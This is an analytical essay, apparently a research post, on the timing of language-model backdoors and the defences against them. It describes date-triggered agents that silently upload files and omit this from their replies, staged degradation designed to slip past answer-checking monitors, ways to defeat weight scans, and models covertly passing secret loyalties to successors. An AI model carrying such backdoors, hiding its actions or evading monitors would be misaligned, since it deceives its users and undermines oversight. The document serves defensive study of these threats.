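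The models issued the extra command on at least 99.6% of requests when the year was 2026, and on at most 0.6% when it was earlier. Averaged over 18 benchmarks, the larger poisoned model scored within about half a percentage point of the original. The smaller one scored about six points lower, which a careful buyer might have noticed. Tests of safety and factual accuracy did not reliably separate the poisoned models from clean ones fine-tuned in the same way.

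The backdoor was hard to notice in conversation even when it was active. The backdoored models never mentioned the upload in their replies, although the original models mentioned it more than 90% of the time when the researchers put the same command in those models' history. The backdoored models learned to omit the upload because their training examples contained replies written as if it had not happened.

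But the researchers could sometimes expose the dormant backdoor by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At temperatures well above normal, the poisoned models issued the command on 2–4% of requests with the wrong year. A clean model never did so in 12,000 trials. If each request has an independent 2% chance of exposing the command, 200 requests have a 98% chance of exposing it at least once, so the test takes little computation. However, the researchers knew which command to look for, and a real defender would have to recognise it as malicious. The researchers also tested only one payload, one trigger and one family of models.

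### The odds of staying hidden

A simple model shows how much depends on such tests. Suppose that defenders find dormant backdoors at a constant rate of h per month. The probability that a backdoor is still undiscovered after T months is e<sup>−hT</sup>. Suppose also that owners replace their models with clean ones at a rate of r per month. The probability that the backdoor is still in place then falls to e<sup>−(h + r)T</sup>. With r at one-twelfth, or one replacement a year on average, the results are:

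| | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h = 0.02, no replacement | 89% | 79% | 62% |
| h = 0.2, no replacement | 30% | 9% | under 1% |
| h = 0.02, yearly replacement | 54% | 29% | 8% |
| No detection, yearly replacement | 61% | 37% | 14% |

Even an undetectable backdoor would have only a 37% chance of lasting a year in a model that its owner replaces about once a year. At the lower detection rate, ordinary upgrades remove the backdoor about four times as often as detection does.

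Nobody knows the value of h. Studies of detectors don't show how often owners scan their models or how well the scans would detect a real attacker's backdoor. The replacement rate is also unknown and surely varies a lot. A chatbot company may change models every few months, while a factory may keep the model built into a machine for years.

The detection rate is unlikely to stay constant either. A scan that misses the poisoning this month will probably miss it next month if nothing about the scan changes, so repeating it adds little. Better detectors would raise the rate, and so would more users if they share what they find. If 1,000 companies run the same model and each has a monthly rate of 0.00002, their combined rate is 0.02. An attacker who wants a popular model for its reach therefore also faces more people who might detect the poisoning.

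Replacing a model protects its owner only if the new model is clean. A company that moves to the developer's next version may get the same backdoor, because the developer may have trained both versions on the same poisoned pages.

### When it pays to wait

An attacker who can supply the trigger can act at any hour. *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats Using Game-Theory* points out that security staff have to fit their work around the organisation's ordinary business. But the attacker risks losing the backdoor with every month of waiting, and so needs a reason to wait.

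Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, worked out when waiting is worth the risk. They had secret flaws in software in mind, but their model applies equally well to a planted backdoor. It uses two probabilities:

- Persistence, P, is the probability that the backdoor will still work next year if the attacker doesn't use it now.
- Stealth, S, is the probability that it will still work next year if the attacker does use it now.

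The attacker knows what is at stake this year but not what will be at stake in later years. They choose a threshold K and use the backdoor whenever the stakes, s, are at least K. The value of the backdoor, V, is then

V = Pr(s ≥ K) · (G(K) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ K)) · wPV

where G(K) is the average gain in the years when the attacker acts, and w discounts next year's gains. The first part covers years when the attacker acts, collects the gain and may keep the backdoor. The second covers years when they wait. Solving for V gives

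V = Pr(s ≥ K) · G(K) / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ K) · w(P − S)]

Suppose the roll of a die sets each year's stakes, from 1 to 6. Let P be 0.8, S be 0.4 and w be 0.9. With a threshold of 3, the attacker acts in four years out of six and gains 4.5 on average. The top of the fraction is 4/6 × 4.5 = 3, the bottom is 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.52, and the value is 5.77. The other thresholds do worse:

| Act if the stakes are at least | Share of years | Average gain | Value of the backdoor |
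| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 of 6 | 3.5 | 5.47 |
| 2 | 5 of 6 | 4.0 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 4 of 6 | 4.5 | 5.77 |
| 4 | 3 of 6 | 5.0 | 5.43 |
| 5 | 2 of 6 | 5.5 | 4.58 |
| 6 | 1 of 6 | 6.0 | 2.94 |

Waiting adds only about 5% here, compared with acting every year. It adds more when rare events matter far more than ordinary ones. If the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the same equation gives a best threshold of 8, and waiting for a stake of at least 8 adds 24%.

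The persistence of 0.8 in this example is close to the 79% chance of surviving a year at the lower detection rate if the owner doesn't replace the model. Yearly replacement reduces that chance to 29%. If persistence (P) is 0.3 and S is half of that, the attacker in the die example does best by acting every year, however low the stakes, so a long wait makes sense only if the owner keeps the same model.

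Stealth encourages an attacker to use a backdoor early, unlike persistence, which rewards waiting. If using the backdoor barely raises the risk of discovery, as with an occasional subtle flaw in generated code, the attacker has no reason to save it. A payload that everyone would notice, such as wiping an organisation's files, is worth saving for a crisis.

The stakes for ordinary criminals are roughly constant, because a stolen card number is worth about the same in any month. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that criminals should act as soon and as often as they can. This fits the cryptocurrency miners and password-stealing malware found on Hugging Face, which started working as soon as a victim ran them. A government may care much more about one week of a war than about years of peace, so it has more reason to wait.

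The paper's case studies offer weaker support than its equation does. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, relied on four unknown software flaws, so it had low persistence, but it went undetected for 17 months. Prompt use was therefore the right choice under the model. In another case, China halted exports of rare-earth materials in 2010 during a dispute with Japan. The paper judges this premature because importing countries then invested in other suppliers. The researchers estimated stealth and persistence after the event in both cases, so the examples illustrate the model more than they test it.

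Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, object that the model defines stakes too vaguely, treats each year's stakes as unrelated to the previous year's, and omits the losses an attacker suffers on discovery, such as diplomatic damage. In their own model, if gains and losses stay constant or shrink steadily, the attacker should act immediately or never. Delay has value only if the gains might change.

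They then simulated gains that rise or fall at random. The best time to act varied widely with the size of the changes, but finding it required the whole sequence of gains, which no attacker could know in advance. Neither paper gives an attacker a reliable date to act. Both conclude that a backdoor's owner should wait only if a much better opportunity may come along.

### Triggers with a built-in delay

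An attacker may not be able to reach the model on the chosen day, but can build the timing into the trigger, as in the *SilentCall* experiments. Unlike Mir2k's late change to a chat template, a date trigger works in every copy of the model.

With a date trigger, the attacker must choose the activation date when planting the backdoor and can't postpone it if the crisis comes a year later than expected. The trigger also works only if the software around the model puts the date in the prompt. A tester can type in any date, so trying 100 requests with each of the next 20 years takes only 2,000 runs. As with the high-temperature test, somebody still has to recognise the payload. The test could also miss a backdoor that needs both the right year and a second condition, such as a particular customer's name.

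News can also serve as a time-based trigger. *SilentCall* cites experiments by Price and colleagues (2024) with backdoors designed to respond to headlines about events after a model's training data ended. Testers can't look up next year's headlines, although they can invent plausible ones. The attacker doesn't control when such events happen and may not know which one will set off the backdoor first.

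A backdoor that activates on the model's thousandth use is harder to build, because the weights alone can't record how many times the model has been used. The attacker has to store that count somewhere else.

Ding and colleagues tested their counting module on BERT, an older language model, and set it to activate at 500 triggers. The attack almost never succeeded during the first 400 triggers, succeeded occasionally between 400 and 500, and nearly always succeeded after that. The module reduced accuracy on clean inputs by less than one percentage point. It also survived a repair that removed 10% of the model's neurons, because the counting took place elsewhere.

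The researchers concede that someone who inspects the model's structure by hand may discover the module. The count also returns to zero by default whenever the owner reloads the model, so a company that restarts its servers every week could keep postponing the attack without knowing it. The attacker could prevent this by saving the count to disk, but an investigator could find it there.

*Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (Imu, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate controller that makes a model deteriorate in stages. The controller counts the different trigger words that have appeared and passes the model a hidden token for the current stage. At first the model reasons correctly. Then it leaves out a necessary step, then makes an error but still gives the right answer, and finally gets both the reasoning and the answer wrong. A monitor that checks only final answers would miss the two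 middle stages. But the attacker needs access to both the model's training and the software that prepares its input, and an inspector can look for the controller in that software.

Many agents store notes between sessions, so an agent may already have a place to keep the count. *Stateful Agent Backdoors* (2026) describes attacks that record their progress in this memory. It also cites Salem and colleagues (2026), who hid the record in the model's own outputs, so that text from one interaction carries the count into the next. These methods need no added module, but they still keep the record outside the weights. A defender can therefore reset the count by deleting the stored text, even without being able to read it.

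A backdoor can also use a shorter delay by waiting for a conversation to grow long. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a "time bomb" that activates as a conversation grows and leaks its history through a call to other software. It activated only 1.0% of the time in conversations of fewer than 500 tokens. It often activated in longer ones without any text from the attacker, though some attempts failed even at the greatest lengths. The delay depends on the conversation's length, so it starts again with each new chat. Such a trigger could get past a tester who asks only short questions, but it can't wait for a particular month.

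The owner can also start the attack by accident. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues in which fine-tuning the model activates the backdoor. The delay may last for months, until the owner decides to fine-tune. In most of these designs, the attacker can delay the payload but cannot choose exactly when it activates. Only an attacker who can still deliver the trigger at the chosen time benefits fully from the third premise.

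### After activation

Experience with ordinary software suggests that discovery can be slow. One study that Axelrod and Iliev cite found that attacks exploiting a previously unknown flaw last 312 days on average before anyone discloses the flaw. Another study they cite found that about 30% of published flaws remained unpatched a month later. Repairing a poisoned model can take much longer than installing a patch.

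However, the owner can usually stop the damage long before it finishes a repair. In the timeline, the bank keeps using the assistant for three months after it discovers the problem. It could instead switch the assistant off the same day and have its programmers work without it or use another company's model. This would shorten the exposure window from six months to three, and the slow repair would be an inconvenience rather than a security risk. The exposure window therefore depends mostly on how long discovery takes.

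For some payloads, discovery can be almost immediate. To upload a file, an agent has to issue a command, which a monitor can check before it runs. In the *SilentCall* experiments, a small classifier examines each command in about four milliseconds and sends the most suspicious ones to a language model, which reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies the command. Together, they caught every malicious upload in a test on 10,007 commands and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. The monitoring added about half a second per command on average.

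At that rate, an agent that issues 1,000 legitimate commands a day would cause about 17 false alarms. All the malicious commands in the test were the same upload, so the perfect detection rate is weak evidence of how well the monitor would detect other attacks. This kind of monitor may not help with a coding assistant that writes a subtle flaw, since the user did ask it to save a file.

Even a short exposure window is too long if the payload does all its harm at once. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a scenario in which a company runs the same agent on its laptops, build servers and cloud accounts. After months of normal behaviour, the agents read an email that contains the trigger and try to delete everything they can reach. They would all fail at the same time, and any with access to the backups could delete them too. Restoring an agent's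 old memory or configuration might also restore the hidden instructions.

Someone other than the person who planted the backdoor could discover the trigger and send the email first, which is another risk of leaving a backdoor in place for years. As of 5 August 2026, the paper had found no public record of an attack that went all the way from dormant backdoor to widespread destruction, though that record would not include backdoors that are still dormant. Researchers had demonstrated the separate parts of such an attack.

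### Passing a hidden loyalty to the next model

Replacing a model would no longer end the attack if the old model could pass its hidden behaviour to the new one. Some researchers who study how AI could help a small group seize power expect this to become possible once AI systems do most AI research. They are mainly concerned about secret loyalties, where a model covertly serves one person or government. If such a model helped train its successor, it could alter the training data or process to give the successor the same loyalty, and the attacker would have to plant the loyalty only once.

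If each new model had an 80% chance of inheriting the loyalty, only one replacement in five would remove it, and the rate of loss through replacement would fall from one-twelfth to one-sixtieth a month. In the survival model, with a detection rate of 0.02 a month, this would raise the loyalty's chance of lasting a year from 29% to 64%.

These researchers also argue that an attacker would wait for that point before planting anything. They give several reasons:

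- A loyal model gains its owner little if it can't yet do anything important with its position.
- A model that can't influence its successor forces the attacker to plant the loyalty again in each generation. If every attempt carries a 10% risk of getting caught, the attacker has only a 66% chance of getting through four generations.
- The first model that can just about manage the task might need so much time and computing power that someone would notice. A later model could do it more easily.
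- Planting a complex loyalty is difficult technical work, and a capable AI researcher could do most of it for the attacker.

The argument is coherent, but nobody has demonstrated all its steps together. In experiments on subliminal learning, a model passed on a preference, such as a favourite animal, through training data that had no visible connection to that preference. It is unclear whether anything as complex as loyalty to a person could be passed on the same way. Imu and colleagues cite a related attack, VIA, which spreads poison through text that one model generates to train another. It requires developers to train new models on the output of old ones, but it doesn't require AI to do the research.

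The loyalty would also have to survive the rest of the successor's training. If the old model plants it nine months into a year-long training run, the remaining three months of legitimate training could weaken or remove it. The attacker could plant it near the end instead, but developers often continue training their models after release. Training the successor to resist changes to its loyalty might help the loyalty last, but the successor would then have another behaviour to hide from its developer. The loyalty might also broaden, so that a model trained to favour one dictator starts praising dictators in general, which people would notice.

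An attacker who waits to plant a loyalty, rather than planting a backdoor early and waiting to use it, gives up the head start and will face whatever defences exist by then. They may also lose the access they have now. An employee who can alter a training run this year may work somewhere else by the time models are capable enough, and a stolen password may no longer work. An attacker who might lose access may therefore do better to plant a simple backdoor now than to wait for the chance to plant a better one.

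## How time helps the defender

Anyone who plants a backdoor has to commit to it before seeing the defences it will meet. A case where ordinary people did the poisoning, to protect their privacy, shows most clearly how much this handicap matters.

### Poison that must beat every later model

Fawkes and LowKey are free tools that slightly alter photos of a person's face before the person posts them. A face-recognition system that trains on the altered photos should learn the wrong features and then fail to recognise the person in ordinary photos. Fawkes came out in July 2020 and had 500,000 downloads by April 2021. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argued that Fawkes gave its users a false sense of security. In their analysis, the person posting photos is the attacker and the company training the system is the defender.

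Researchers usually treat poisoning as a one-round game in which the attacker alters the data and the defender trains on it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues add more rounds, and in each one the attacker posts new photos and the defender can train on everything collected so far. Both sides may change their methods between rounds, but the attacker can't change photos that the defender already has. If the defender finds a training method that resists all the poison used up to last year, it can train on photos from that period and ignore newer ones. Faces change slowly, so a system trained on photos of someone at 20 can still recognise them at 30, even if they have since poisoned their newer photos with a better tool.

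The researchers tested this on more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. They altered all of one person's training photos, tested the system on unaltered ones, and repeated this for 20 people. Against an older recogniser, the tools raised the error rate from 8% to between 55% and 77%. Newer recognisers did much better, although nobody had trained them to resist the tools. Fawkes failed against MagFace, which came out eight months later. LowKey, released in January 2021, worked against MagFace but failed against a recogniser the researchers built from CLIP, an OpenAI image model released the same month.

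These dates are weaker evidence about time than they seem. The original Fawkes fooled only the recogniser it was designed to fool, so it failed against others from the start. The April 2021 update worked against several older recognisers, but MagFace was already a month old. A separate test shows the effect of time better. Pictures of objects altered to fool a group of leading models from 2015 also fooled other models of that period, but had almost no effect on much later ones.

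Updating Fawkes didn't protect people who had already used it. On one recogniser, the error rate was 100% if the new version had altered all of a person's photos, but 6% if the old version had altered half of them.

A company that doesn't want to wait can run the public tools on other people's photos and train its system to treat the altered and original versions alike. A system trained this way made no more errors on people who used the tools than on anyone else.

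### How a backdoor changes the game

Someone who alters their photos can't adapt the attack later, because they don't control the pictures that a security camera takes. The owner of a backdoor often can, since they may be able to choose when and where to present the trigger. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that evasion attacks, which alter the input at the time of use, favour the attacker because the defender must commit to a defence first. A backdoor resembles both kinds of attack. The attacker can't rewrite the rule in a released model's weights, but can see which companies use the model and trigger it where monitoring is weakest.

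Waiting also hurts the defender more. A company that fails to recognise a face this year can run the same picture through a better system next year. But if a coding assistant has been writing security flaws into a bank's software for six months, a detector released in the seventh month can't recover data already stolen.

Better models don't automatically remove backdoors. Fawkes exploited quirks that later facial-recognition models didn't share, but a newer language model trained on the same poisoned pages can learn the same backdoor. Defenders benefit from the delay only if they use it to build better detectors, find the poison or change how models are trained.

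### Votes among models from different months

One way to change the training is to limit how much influence any period's data can have. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, start from the fact that an attacker can post almost unlimited amounts of poison but can't post it in the past. They measure an attack in two ways:

- Earliness is the time from the first poisoned example to the end of data collection.
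- Duration is the time from the first poisoned example to the last.

Earliness and duration both include the months at each end. If an attacker posts poison from March to May and the developer collects data until December, the earliness is ten months and the duration is three.

Their defence, temporal aggregation, trains a new model each month on recent data only. The latest k models then vote on every answer. If the poison began τ months ago, it can have affected only the newest τ models. The winning answer is therefore guaranteed to be the same as it would have been without the poison if, for every rival answer,

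V<sub>winner</sub> ≥ V<sub>rival</sub> + τ

Here V counts only the votes of the models that are too old to be affected. The rule assumes the worst, that all τ newer models would otherwise have voted for the rival. (If the rival would win a tie, the winner needs one more vote.)

Suppose five models, each trained on one month from January to May, sort news headlines into sections. All five put a headline in "politics", which would win any tie:

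| Poison began in | Models possibly affected | Safe votes for "politics" | Most votes a rival could have had | Guaranteed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May | 1 | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| April | 2 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| March | 3 | 2 | 3 | No |

If January's model had voted for "business" instead, the guarantee would cover only poison that began in May. With poison that began in April, "politics" would have only two safe votes, and "business" could have three.

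A short burst of poison is easier to handle. If each model trains on a single month of data, a two-month burst can affect only two of the five models, whenever it happens, and the three clean models outvote them if they agree. The affected models eventually drop out of the vote. If each model trains on n months of data, a burst of τ months can affect up to τ + n − 1 models.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 headlines from 2012 to 2017. A single model chose the correct section out of 41 for 54% of headlines, and a vote among 24 monthly models was only slightly less accurate. For a sizeable share of headlines, the guarantee covered poisoning that began as much as 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted as long as 6 to 9 months.

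The method needed little compute because all 24 voters shared RoBERTa, an existing language model that turned each headline into 768 numbers. Only a small final layer was trained on the monthly data. The guarantee does not cover RoBERTa's training, so poisoned data there could have affected every vote at once.

To protect a large language model fully, a developer would have to train every voter from scratch. If the developer split 11 trillion tokens among 24 models with 520 billion weights each, each model would train on about 460 billion tokens. That is less than one token per weight, compared with about 21 for a single model of the same size trained on all the data. The voters would be much weaker than that model, and each answer would take 24 times as much computation. The developer would also need a way to count votes on free text, since two good answers rarely match word for word.

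Even then, an attacker who starts more than a year early and keeps posting could get around the vote, because they can affect most of the 24 voters. The method also relies on accurate dates. An attacker who buys a lapsed domain can serve new poison from an old address, and a developer that dates the page by when it was first listed will assign the poison to the wrong period.

### Who moves last inside an AI company

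Researchers who study secret loyalties have sketched three levels of protection for AI companies, which they call plans A, B and C. The plans differ in what an attacker can still change after the defenders have done their work:

| | What the company does | What this lets defenders do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan C | Audits the trained model | Look for hidden behaviour in the model they receive |
| Plan B | Also stops anyone from swapping the deployed model or its standing instructions | Know that customers use the model they audited |
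| Plan A | Also keeps a tamper-proof record of all the training data | Filter the data, search it later and use it to guide audits |

The researchers suspect that leading companies are at plan C. Under that plan, an insider can wait until the audit is over and then replace the model with a poisoned one that nobody has tested. Better detectors would not help, because the swap happens after the audit.

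Under plan B the company moves last. The attacker has to finish the backdoor before the audit and can't revise it afterwards. The company can scan the model with a method the attacker has never seen, or train it further in the hope of removing a backdoor that the scan missed.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) trained six models, each with several backdoors, to ignore one trigger and measured what happened to the other backdoors. These included backdoors that switched the language to French or German, changed the capitalisation or produced a fixed sentence. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did removing the capitalisation backdoors. Training on similar text without any triggers had no such effect.

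The researchers suggest that a developer could plant its own backdoors and then remove them, which might also remove an attacker's. But the fixed-sentence backdoors still worked almost every time after the researchers removed other types. The developer would therefore need to plant a backdoor similar to the attacker's without knowing anything about the attacker's. The experiment did not test complex payloads such as insecure code.

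### Records that an attacker cannot rewrite

Plan A adds a fixed record of the data that defenders can search years later. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storing files so that nobody can alter them once they are written, keeping copies in several places and regularly checking their hashes. The company would log every filter it applied, along with the address and collection time of each web page. For text written by AI, it would record which model wrote it, because a poisoned model could pass on hidden behaviour through that text.

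Each entry in the record can also include the hash of the entry before it, so anyone who changes an old entry has to change every later hash. An outside organisation that holds a copy of the latest hash can detect the change. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a signed record for each released model that lists its datasets, code, software versions, settings and random seeds, and ties them to the hash of the model file.

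Suppose somebody discovers in 2028 that a group of web pages contained poison when a developer collected them in 2026. With complete records, the developer can tell which models it trained on those pages, and when. It can also run its 2028 filters on the 2026 data. The attacker may have deleted the original pages, but can't remove the archived copies. The records and copies restore much of the advantage that the face-recognition company had, though they don't undo any harm done in the meantime.

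The filters have to be extremely accurate. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 in the training data can post 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne make a similar calculation and conclude that even extraordinarily accurate filters would let enough poison through. They also cite Phantom Transfer, an attack whose poisoned examples got past an AI judge even after researchers told the judge exactly how the attack worked.

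Storing the training data costs much less than storing every version of the model. At about four bytes per token, 11 trillion tokens take up 44 terabytes. Banerjee and Aarne would also like companies to save a copy of the model at every training step, but expect this to cause a major storage bottleneck. At two bytes per weight, one copy of a model with 520 billion weights takes up about one terabyte, so 100,000 steps would need about 100,000 terabytes. Companies are likely to keep far fewer copies, which makes it harder to establish exactly when a model changed.

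### Proofs that a model came from its stated data

A company's training records may omit data that an insider added. Proofs of training are meant to let a checker confirm the records without repeating the whole run. In an early scheme, *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), the trainer saves copies of the model during training, and the checker retrains a few short stretches to see whether each copy leads to the next. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) analyses fake proofs that pass this check but take less computation than honest training.

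*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a way to make training records harder to forge. The trainer has to calculate the random seed from a hash of the dataset, and the seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one character of the data therefore changes the whole order, so a forger can't easily design a false dataset that leads to the real model. A model also does unusually well on examples it has just seen, so the checker tests whether each saved copy of the model fits the data recorded immediately before it.

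These new tests add only about 1.3% to the cost of training. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions of data, which would include a few hundred poisoned documents, and so can't detect an inserted backdoor.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, address this gap. Their software takes a fingerprint of the data and the model at every training step and adds it to a signed chain. It then repeats a random 1% of the steps to check that the declared data produces the recorded result. If an insider adds secret data to k steps, the chance of catching at least one is

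1 − 0.99<sup>k</sup>

The chance of catching the insider is about 92% if the insider spreads 250 documents over 250 steps, but only 18% if the insider can fit the poison into 20 steps. Repeating more steps would raise that chance but take more computing. In tests on models with up to 2 billion weights, the system added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use in the main set-up. It depends on a sealed program on the trainer's own machine, which Liu and Sharma assume the trainer can't forge or alter.

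A valid proof doesn't show that the declared data was clean, so proofs are most useful against insiders. They still help against outsiders, because the poison has to be somewhere in the declared data, where a later search may find it.

### Scanning old models again

A company can also keep the models themselves and scan them whenever a new detector comes out. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a method that suits such scans because it analyses a fine-tuned model's weights without running the model. It needs no examples of the trigger and can pick out one of the trigger's tokens as the most likely trigger token in the vocabulary. Khilar fixed the detection rule before testing it on newly designed triggers.

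The same paper shows how to defeat the scan. An attacker can keep the backdoor's training out of the part of the model that the scan reads, and then disguise that part. The scan then succeeded on 0 of 16 models. In the eight models where the disguise was random noise, the backdoor still worked every time. But an attacker needs to know about the scan to do this. Someone who released a backdoored model in 2024 could not have prepared for a method published in November 2026, and can't alter the copies that companies have stored.

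Several imperfect detectors can be useful together. If each has a 30% chance of finding a certain backdoor and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one of five finds it is 83%. If each wrongly flags 1% of clean models, the five together would flag about 5%. In practice the detectors may share blind spots, so the real gain could be much smaller.

Progress of this kind would change the results of the survival model used to argue that time favours the attacker. A backdoor would have a 62% chance of staying undiscovered for two years if the monthly detection rate stayed at 0.02, but only about a 15% chance if the rate rose steadily to 0.14 over that time. These rates are invented, and detection rates would rise only if owners repeated their scans.

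Scanning a retired model can still be worthwhile. If a company finds a backdoor in last year's coding assistant, it can recheck the programs the assistant wrote, as long as it kept a record of them. Customers who use a closed model over the internet don't have its weights, so they depend on the provider to scan it.

### Five arguments that the defender has the edge

Some researchers see further advantages for defenders against secret loyalties. An argument from May 2026 gives five reasons to think that a loyalty somebody planted is easier to stop than accidental misalignment, in which a model develops harmful goals that nobody intended:

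1. Defenders can copy the attacker's method, study the resulting models and learn to recognise them.
2. An attacker who uses an AI researcher to plant the loyalty has to give it instructions, which a company can monitor.
3. Different companies' models are unlikely to serve the same person, so they can check each other's work.
4. Once a company catches the attacker, it can stop that person from trying again.
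5. Only a limited number of people or governments are plausible beneficiaries, so auditors can test for each one.

Most of these points compare one threat with another. Nobody can fire or prosecute a training process that goes wrong by accident, so the chance of catching the culprit is an advantage of facing a human attacker. But it doesn't follow that defenders usually catch the culprit, or do so in time. The comparison also leaves out that human attackers, unlike accidental misalignment, can study the defences and design around them.

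Copying the attack helps only if the defender guesses the method roughly right. The argument's proponents call this a weak claim. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* supports it for triggers taught through poisoned labels, but only if the defender already has examples of the trigger. In practice, those examples would come from deliberate testing or from investigating a past attack, which may be too late to protect that attack's first victims.

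Monitoring the instructions given to a company's own AI can catch an employee who asks it to prepare poisoned data, but not someone who prepares the data elsewhere with another model or posts it on the web.

Testing for particular beneficiaries is more promising. The argument's estimate is about 25 high-priority candidates, or between 500 and 2,000 if auditors include every insider with the necessary access. Even 1,000 tests for each of 2,000 names would take only two million runs. But if the test for each name has a 1% false-alarm rate, auditors would wrongly flag about 20 of the 2,000 names in a clean model. An attacker can also train the model to pass the obvious tests. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* agrees that having a specific beneficiary to look for helps defenders, but reports that secret loyalties in openly available models can already evade audits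 that rely on prompts alone. Testing for beneficiaries is also less useful against simple backdoors, because insecure code need not favour any named person.

Checking models against each other assumes that an attacker reaches only one company. Suppose each of three companies has a 5% chance of releasing a poisoned model. If those risks are independent, the chance that all three do so is 1 in 8,000. But companies collect much of the same public text, so one set of poisoned pages could affect all three and raise that chance to nearly 5%. Companies that build on the same open model also share any backdoors in it. Even a clean model may miss a subtle flaw in another model's code.

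### What attackers can learn in advance

Defenders gain an advantage if they develop a new detection method after a model's release, because the attacker could not have tested the model against it. But attackers who control a finished model can test it against every published detector before release, so the known methods will be much less useful.

Banerjee and Aarne want companies to keep their data filters secret and to divide the work so that few employees know the whole system. They also suggest that companies occasionally plant data they know is poisoned, to check that nobody has weakened the filters. But secrecy slows the work and gives a lot of power to the few people who understand every part. It also prevents outside researchers from testing the filters and smaller companies from using them.

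Plans A, B and C propose exercises to find out how much it helps to keep audits secret. An attacking team would first try to get past a fixed set of audits, receiving more data, more access and more chances to practise until it succeeded. The defending team would then improve its methods against that attack. If the attackers won only when they could practise against the audits, companies would have a strong reason to keep some of them private. If the defenders kept losing even when they moved last, better records and tighter control of the training process would matter more than another detector.
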